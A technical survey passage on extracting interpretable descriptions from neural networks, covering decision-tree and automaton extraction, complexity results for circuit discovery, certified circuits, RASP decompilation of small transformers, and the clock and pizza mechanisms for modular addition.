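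Suppose a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has learned this tree: if x₁ is on, the answer is yes when x₂ is on, and if x₁ is off, the answer is yes when x₃ is on. All inputs are equally likely. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List the 200 conditions on a single input, from "x₁ on" to "x₁₀₀ off".
2. For each condition, look for a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether it holds. This is a linear probe. Keep the conditions that small weights can predict well. By assumption, "x₁ on" and "x₁ off" pass.
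3. Extend each surviving condition with one more input, on or off. If only those two survive, this gives 2 × 198 = 396 pairs, compared with 19,800 possible pairs.
4. Score each condition by running the network on random inputs. Count +1 for a yes and −1 for a no if the condition holds, count 0 if it doesn't, and take the average. "x₁ on, x₂ on" scores ¼ and "x₁ on, x₂ off" scores −¼. "x₁ on, x₃ on" scores 0, because x₂ is on in half of those cases.
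5. Choose the tree whose leaves have the largest total score, ignoring signs, and label each leaf by its sign. When x₁ is on, testing x₂ contributes ½ and testing x₃ contributes nothing. When x₁ is off, testing x₃ contributes ½.

The fidelity of a tree is (1 + total)/2. The true tree has a total of 1 and a fidelity of 100 percent, while a tree that tests x₃ on both sides has a total of ½ and a fidelity of 75 percent. For deeper trees, the algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3, then builds the best tree from the leaves up, storing the best subtree for each condition to avoid recomputing it.

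The search stays small because activations of limited size can encode only a limited number of ANDs with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that they can encode at most 2^(3k+4) τ²B² ANDs of k conditions this way, where τ limits the size of the weights and B the size of the activations. The number of inputs does not appear in this limit. When all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of inputs and neurons, and the other quantities. For other distributions, the running time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

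Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to reproduce random trees with 100 inputs, five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. The practical version kept a fixed number of the best-predicted conditions at each level. At depth 2, keeping ten conditions recovered all five trees with 2,141 probes. At depth 5, keeping ten gave fidelities of 69 to 81 percent, while keeping 1,000 gave perfect fidelity on four trees and 97 percent on the fifth, using about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible probes. The assumption seems to hold well enough for networks trained on small trees, but it has no obvious counterpart for a network that has learned something no small tree can express.

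### Networks that run an algorithm on a graph

Some functions that a short procedure can compute have no small decision tree. One example is deciding whether a graph with n vertices has a path of at most two links from vertex 1 to vertex n. The path can go through any of the other n − 2 vertices, and to rule out each one, a tree must find that one of its two links is missing. This takes at least 2ⁿ⁻² leaves, which is over a million for 22 vertices. A graph network can answer by starting with vertex 1 marked and applying a short local rule twice. The rule marks every vertex that has a marked neighbour, and marked vertices stay marked.

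Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, extend Boix-Adserà's algorithm to procedures like this. The extracted model is a graph network that applies a local rule, a decision tree of depth r, for l rounds. The assumption is stronger than before, because for every AND on a path of the local tree, the original network has to encode, as a weighted sum, the result of running all l rounds with that AND as the rule.

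The running time is polynomial in 2^(nrl), among other quantities, so Le and Weber describe the algorithm as efficient only for a fixed number of vertices, a constant number of rounds and shallow trees. Their largest experiment has six vertices, six rounds and trees of depth 5. For these values 2^(nrl) is 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, so they ran a simplified version of the algorithm.

The results were mixed. At depths 2 and 3 the original networks were always right, while the extracted models were right on 74 to 76 percent of inputs at depth 2 and 90 to 91 percent at depth 3. Trying every possible condition at depth 2 did not help, which suggests that the errors came from assembling the tree. The assumption also held up poorly at these depths. Le and Weber trained the probes to minimise squared error, and the average error on test inputs was 0.21 at depth 2 and 0.33 at depth 3, compared with a squared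 error of 0.25 for always answering one half. The probes did better at depths 4 and 5, but there the original networks were right on only 88 and 79 percent of inputs, and the extracted models on 63 to 69 percent.

### Questions about a finished model

One reason to extract a tree is that some questions are easier to answer about a tree than about a network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain single decisions made by three kinds of yes-or-no model. One kind is the decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin but never test the same input twice on a path. Ordinary decision trees are a special case.

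| Exact question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of the input values guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of input values guarantee the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
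| If some values are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Craven's five-input unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and constant −9, is a linear model. If only inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, the answer is yes, and switching off input 1 alone changes it to no. If input 1 is fixed as on, eight of the 16 ways to set the other four inputs give a yes. Counting is easy here because there are few inputs, but it is hard for linear models in general. Neither linear models nor trees are therefore easier to explain in every respect. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. When the model is an extracted tree, the answers describe the tree and may be wrong about the network wherever the two disagree.

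Showing that a model is needlessly complex can also be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks whether one input of a fixed system can be removed, meaning that the remaining inputs still determine every decision. Two cases that differ only in that input but lead to different decisions prove that it cannot be removed, but proving that it can be removed requires ruling out every such pair, which is hard. The question is coNP-complete if the system is given as a compact circuit and every combination of input values can occur. If some combinations cannot occur, there may be several alternative sets of inputs to keep, and deciding whether some set within a size limit is enough is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

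Simas illustrates this with a digit classifier that divides an image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine the classifier's predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 are needed to determine them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. The classifier is a decision tree whose leaves divide the images into boxes, so Simas could establish this by comparing pairs of boxes with different predictions instead of checking every image.

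### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces some behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many versions of this search in multilayer networks. In the basic version, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most u neurons, with all the others removed, gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both versions remain intractable even for networks with a limited number of layers, or if the circuit may be somewhat larger than the smallest one.

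It is also NP-complete to decide whether removing at most u neurons can change the output on a given input. Some weaker goals are easy, such as finding the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one list and to none in another. It is also easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output.

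A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because the whole network works and the empty one does not. If we remove the neurons in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, and a binary search finds such a removal in about ten checks for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit can still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so changes little, succeed mainly at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

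### Whether trained networks are hard cases

Hardness proofs typically construct special networks whose weights encode a logical puzzle. Training on photographs or text need not produce such networks. People also often solve NP-complete problems in practice. Modern solvers handle many large logical formulas, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input circuit problems can be translated into such formulas. Training can also give a network a helpful structure, as in Boix-Adserà's experiments or graph networks that split one formula search into several smaller ones.

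Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might be easy cases but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which different search methods found conflicting circuits, or circuits that did not match the network on new inputs. This evidence is fairly weak, because a search can also fail when the method is poor or no small circuit exists.

### Circuits with certificates

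Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what researchers can currently prove about circuits in trained networks. They start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. After each removal, they use a verification program to try to prove that the full network and the remaining circuit, given the same input, produce outputs within a fixed tolerance of each other. The proof must cover every input in a region, here all small changes to the pixels of a few images. If it succeeds, they leave the component out. For comparison, they build circuits the ordinary way, by checking only the original images, and then use the verifier to see which of these circuits stay within the tolerance over the whole region.

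| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that held up | Certified circuit: average size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
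| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The ordinary circuits took less than a second each. All of the certified circuits held up, by construction, and were only slightly larger. The comparison leaves out the cases, at most 5 percent, in which the verifier ran out of time on an ordinary circuit.

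The certificates cover very small regions. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large to the digit images, none of the ordinary circuits remained valid, and the certified ones needed an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they barely simplified the network. The four networks are also tiny. The digit network has 10,479 weights and the largest has roughly 270,000. Hadad and colleagues say that verification tools cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

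They also distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit, using a toy network with two inputs and six components. One component computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute the parity of x₁ and x₂, and one always gives 0. The network outputs the parity of all six values, which equals x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What would break the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component | components 1 to 5 |
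| Locally minimal | removing any single component | components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components | components 2 and 4 |
| Smallest possible | no smaller circuit works | component 1 |

Removing components one at a time can stop too early. For example, a circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 might break if any one of them is removed, but still work if 2 and 3 are removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions under which their certificates have that property. One pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no proper subset of its components works.

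The same property gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. If removing some group of components breaks the network, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues searched for such groups of up to three neurons in the digit network, then calculated the smallest set that includes a member of each. This calculation is itself NP-complete, but a standard solver could complete it at this size. In some runs, the circuit found by removing one neuron at a time matched this limit in size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

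## Experiments on networks that learned a known program

A failed extraction is easier to interpret if researchers trained the network on a task that a known short program can solve, such as sorting a list. If the network gives the right answer on every input, that program describes the network's behaviour exactly, so a method that returns nothing has missed a short description. If the method returns a program, researchers can compare it with the known one.

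This test works only if the network has really learned the task. Researchers can try only a limited number of inputs, and the network may follow a different rule on the rest.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to extract finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a finite set of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A recurrent network works in a similar way, but its state is a list of continuous numbers. In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed dividing the range of each number into intervals and treating every combination of intervals as one state. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. With 50 numbers and two intervals for each, it is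 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead used L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the target. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that only one of the two accepts.

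Suppose a network accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. L\* proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about the empty string (accepted) and "a" (rejected). The answers differ, so the automaton needs at least two states, one accepting and one rejecting.
2. It asks where each further letter leads. "b" is accepted, so b stays in the accepting state. "aa" is accepted, so a second a leads back to it. "ab" is rejected, so b stays in the rejecting state.
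3. It proposes this two-state automaton in an equivalence query, and the answer is that it is correct.

If the network had instead accepted strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, it would have rejected "aa". L\* would then have proposed a two-state automaton that moves to the rejecting state at the first a and stays there. The string "aaa" is a counterexample, and it also shows that "a" and "aa" must lead to different states, because appending "aa" to "a" gives an accepted string while appending it to "aa" does not. L\* therefore adds a third state.

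A membership query can be answered by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton, which they make by dividing the network's state space into regions. They compare it with L\*'s automaton, and when the two classify a string differently, they run the network on that string. If L\*'s automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and start the comparison again. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

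The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, and recovered the correct automaton from each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton matched the language the network was trained on exactly. In one case, the method stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

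Some failures showed that the network had not learned its task. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The extraction soon found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. Its perfect test score had not revealed that it differed from the known program, and they report that such cases were common.

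They found a similar problem in a network trained on balanced brackets. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, but each counterexample let L\* extend its automaton by one more level of nesting. After 400 seconds, the extracted automaton handled eight levels. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata from their two networks reached only two and three levels. The three-level automaton still agreed with its network on 94 percent of the training strings, so an automaton can score high fidelity on a fixed set of strings and still follow a very different rule from the network. The better search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

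### Python programs from recurrent networks

An automaton lists its states individually, which is a clumsy way to describe arithmetic. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned recurrent networks into short Python programs with a method called MIPS. It has four main steps:

1. **Find the smallest network that learns the task.** Five numbers set the network's size, including the length of its hidden state, which gives about 75 million combinations. MIPS searches them roughly from simplest to most complex, training five networks at each size it tries, and looks for the smallest that makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples.
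2. **Put the network into a normal form.** Many different sets of weights compute the same function, because one can change the coordinates of the hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate. Where the network's update is linear, MIPS chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible. It also rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Replace the hidden states with bits or integers.** When the inputs are discrete, the hidden states often fall into tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Clusters on a regular grid can stand for integers. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.
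4. **Find formulas for the updates.** The network is now a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS looks for a short logical formula if the entries are bits. For integers, it tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then a brute-force symbolic regression.

The normal form makes it much easier to see what an extracted program computes. One network had learned to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Without the second step, the program extracted from it has starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as "new a = −b + c + 190". With that step, the program always gives the same output, but it has five variables that hold the last five numbers, and it outputs their sum.

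For binary addition, MIPS recovered the method taught in school. The hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. At each step, the program takes two input digits and the carry from the previous step. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program, though not the network itself, correctly adds any two binary numbers.

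MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks (52 percent), meaning that it produced a program with 100 percent accuracy for each. Michaud and colleagues had already removed every task on which no network reached 100 percent accuracy, so this success rate applies only to tasks that networks can learn perfectly.

That selection also makes the failures more informative. One unsolved task was to output the largest number seen so far, which takes one line of Python. The network for this task made no mistakes on the test examples, so the one-line program has perfect fidelity on them, but MIPS failed to find it. The same is true of the other unsolved tasks that have short programs.

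Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise in the hidden states produced a table with a few wrong entries, which made the search for an exact formula fail even though a person could still see the pattern. In other cases, the network did not use discrete states. For example, a network that outputs the most common number so far can store the balance between candidates as a continuous quantity, which does not form clusters.

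### Programs written in the transformer's own operations

A transformer doesn't carry a single state from one step to the next, so it needs a different language. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation scores how relevant each position in the input is to each other position. An "aggregate" operation averages information from the selected positions. An element-wise operation applies the same function separately at every position.

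Because of this correspondence, a compiler called Tracr can turn a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. No training is involved, so the weights are certain to implement the program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes RASP programs as an effective benchmark for the faithfulness of interpretability methods. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 73 percent of the translations behaved like the original, but only 26 percent were identical to it. Different programs can compute the same function, so even a perfect extraction method may not return the original program. Thurnherr and Riesen caution that compiled weights are very different from trained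 ones, which are dense and unstructured.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from normally trained transformers. The transformers were small versions of GPT-2 with one to four layers, trained on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next at each point in a string. The training inputs were at most 50 symbols long, and the test inputs up to 150. Researchers had previously conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that do this contain such a program.

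The method first translates the whole transformer exactly into a dialect called D-RASP. At the first layer, each position holds the sum of two contributions, one from the symbol there and one from the position itself. The transformer computes how much weight one position gives another by multiplying what the two hold. The product (symbol + position) × (symbol + position) expands into four terms, and each becomes a line of the program. The layer adds its results to what each position already holds, so the next layer has more contributions to multiply.

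The number of lines therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with four attention heads (units that select and aggregate) per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The element-wise operation then doubles that number. Two initial variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000 over four layers. The last layer's four heads compare all pairs of the 2,000 variables before it, which takes about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

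Transformers also contain layer normalisation, a step that divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on all the contributions, so they can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the divisors with fixed numbers barely changes the network's behaviour. They train the fixed numbers and then check the assumption for each network. The translation is exact only if the assumption holds exactly.

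**Causal pruning.** Next, they remove the parts that don't affect the output. They give every connection an adjustable gate, which replaces the signal with a constant when closed. They train the gates to minimise the disagreement with the original network plus a penalty for each open connection. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between large components, then split the remaining ones into finer pieces and prune again. Repeating this with different penalties gives a Pareto front of programs.

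**Replacement by primitives.** The remaining lines still contain tables of numbers taken from the weights. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with a simple pattern from a library, such as "the same symbol" or "the previous position", and accept the replacement if the program still matches the network about as well. If no pattern works, they push the numbers towards zero and whole numbers. They handle element-wise operations similarly, with a library that includes "leave unchanged" and "keep only the largest value".

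They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 percent of random inputs up to 150 symbols long. This is less demanding than the 100 percent accuracy MIPS requires, but an input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network makes a prediction.

| Tasks | Network handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Network failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
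|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The numbers in the table are counts of tasks. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings and chose the network that did best on longer inputs. The three algorithmic tasks that failed were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

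The researchers also trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For sorting, all ten could handle longer inputs and be decompiled. For counting from one number to another, only one could handle longer inputs, and only that one could be decompiled. But on a task that interleaves three majority votes, the method decompiled two of the ten networks even though none reached 90 percent accuracy on the longest inputs.

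### What an extracted program looks like

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. A one-layer network translated into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network into the 16,201,616 lines calculated above. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, so the four-layer network had learned an equally simple method despite being much larger than the task required. The three-line program calculates the frequency of each letter, uses the frequencies as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score.

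A slightly longer program came from a network trained on brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. Here it is with its variables renamed:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| freq = aggregate(all positions, symbol) | Calculates the share of a's, b's and start markers so far |
| m = f(freq) | Turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol |
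| score = project(m, identity) | Passes the scores on unchanged |
| allowed = sigmoid(score) | Allows every symbol with a positive score |

The function f allows another "a" if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the share of start markers. It allows "b" if there are more a's than b's, and it allows the string to end if there are equally many. There is always one start marker, so its share is 1 divided by the length of the string, including the marker. After the start marker and "aab", the shares are 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for the marker. The difference between the first two is 1/4, which is less than four times the marker's share, so another "a" is allowed. After the start marker and "aaaa", the difference is 4/5, which equals four times the marker's share of 1/5, so a fifth "a" is not allowed.

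Huang and colleagues worked out these conditions by examining the inputs and outputs of f. No pattern in their library matched f, so the second line still contains a piece of the original network. Such pieces are common, because library patterns replaced only 34 percent of the select operations, 30 percent of the final projections and 19 percent of the element-wise operations across the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest from plots. A program can therefore be more complex than its number of lines suggests. One program for copying strings has nine lines, but one of its variables has more than 4,000 entries, one for each combination of three symbols.

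Replacing tables with simple patterns can also reduce fidelity. It lowered one program's match from 92 to 80 percent on the interleaved majority votes, and another's from 94 to 86 percent on counting. Both fell below the 90 percent threshold, although some programs extracted from other networks for the same tasks stayed above it.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues argue that networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on rough shortcuts and contain no short program, so they treat a failure to extract one as a finding about the network. They accept that their method can also miss a short program that exists, for example when the layer-norm assumption is false, but say this seems uncommon.

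Some of Huang and colleagues' results support this view. One language consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Theory predicts that a restricted, counting version of RASP cannot express this language, and they could not decompile the network trained on it, even though it scored 100 percent on every test length. The layer-norm assumption is not the only obstacle, because most of the networks that violated it still needed a large share of their connections when the original normalisation was kept.

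The bracket languages are harder to reconcile with it. The method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed for depth 3 because the layer-norm assumption did not hold. The depth-3 network still answered every test input correctly at every length. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above would give a short program that agrees with the network on those inputs, so a short description of its behaviour exists. But there may be no short description of how the network arrives at its answers, which is what the method looks for.

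Another experiment looked at six networks that the method had failed to decompile. They were almost perfect on inputs up to 50 symbols long but mostly failed on the longest ones. Huang and colleagues ran the method again using only the shorter inputs, to test whether it had failed only because it had to reproduce the networks' erratic answers on long inputs. This time it decompiled three of the six. At least two of the other three had been trained on tasks for which the method had extracted short programs from other networks. On short inputs, these networks gave nearly the same answers as those programs, but they seem to have computed them in a more complicated way.

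A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network's behaviour is complex. It is somewhat better evidence that the network's internal computation is complex, provided that the layer-norm assumption holds or that pruning also fails without that assumption. Successful decompilations are more informative, because the program comes from the network's own weights and matches the network's answers on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. It is not yet known whether the method would work on parts of a large language model.

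### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify part of a network before interpreting it, and check the simplified version only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such versions still match the network on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The transformers had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

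Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer. A transformer compares lists of numbers called keys and queries to determine which positions are relevant to each other. The researchers collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which they varied most, and discarded the others. With only four directions left, the simplified model matched nearly 100 percent of the network's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

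The difference also appeared on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the network was correct on about 75 percent of them. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for easy strings but may not separate, say, depth 9 from depth 11.

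The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 directions out of 64. They then measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original network when the network was right. Agreement was generally lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the network had not seen in training, than on Java. The difference was largest when the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier in the function. For these characters, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the unseen languages.

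That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, a mechanism that Huang and colleagues also extracted from a transformer that had learned to copy strings. The head has to identify the right position precisely, so losing a little detail can lead to a wrong answer. Predicting spaces or common keywords depends more on nearby text, and the difference between Java and the other languages was smaller for these predictions. Agreement was no worse on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

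Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions from a wider range of inputs might help in some cases. This may not be enough, because a feature can vary little and still be essential on rare inputs. They also tried a simplification that does not depend on data, making each position in the bracket network use only the most relevant other position instead of a weighted average. This version matched the network closely on new bracket patterns, but on deeper nesting it was right slightly more often than the network. It was closer to the true rule for brackets, so it would underestimate how many mistakes the network makes on deeper nesting.

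## Small networks explained in full, and what the explanation leaves out

Researchers have also worked out by hand what some small networks compute. The best-understood example is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo a prime, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by the prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add modulo 113. It learned from 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

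### Addition on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12 by rotation, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network does something similar with 113 positions. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, P is the prime and k is a whole number called the frequency. In practice, this means storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two trigonometric identities then give the position of the sum:

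cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives a score to every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the right answer always scores highest. For example, if P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so c = 2 scores highest.

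| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score for k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for large primes. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

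### How much of the network the formula covers

The extracted formula is a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights to the network's scores for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, about 1.4 million scores. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variance in those scores.

They also changed the network to check that it relies on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its scores made its predictions clearly worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers, by 70 percent. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the expressions raised the loss by only 3 percent.

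Using the formula's scores instead of the network's also lowered the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula is slightly better at addition than the network it describes. The 5 percent of the variance that the formula doesn't explain seems to be mostly noise that raises the network's loss.

The formula would not have described the same network earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. The circular method then developed gradually, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. A penalty on large weights started to remove the memorised answers only after about 9,400 passes, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The networks never showed this jump without such a penalty or another form of regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats grokking as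 the most complete demonstration that researchers can track a mechanism as it forms.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one whose attention weighted every position equally. The standard one used the method above, which they call Clock. The other also placed the numbers on circles, but used a method they call Pizza.

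Pizza starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b. Seen from the centre of the circle, the midpoint lies at the angle w(a+b)/2 or in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives w(a+b) in both cases. ReLUs can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Clock has to multiply its inputs, which is easier with adjustable attention. The Pizza score for an answer c is

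|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. In the example with P = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both pairs have the same sum. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 percent.

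The comparison is reversed for the whole network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained more networks of the second kind. In the one they studied most closely, the Clock formula accounted for 98 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula for 86 percent, even though the main mechanism was Pizza. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score where the Pizza score is small. Symbolic regression on the network's outputs would probably produce the Clock formula, which fits the scores well but is a poor description of the mechanism.

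Yip and colleagues also filled a gap in the earlier explanations, which had shown what the ReLU layer computes but not how. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its contribution to the score for c is roughly ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ), times the Pizza factor. If the angles covered the whole circle evenly, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

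The neurons approximate this integral the way a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. In the main network, the error was 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency.

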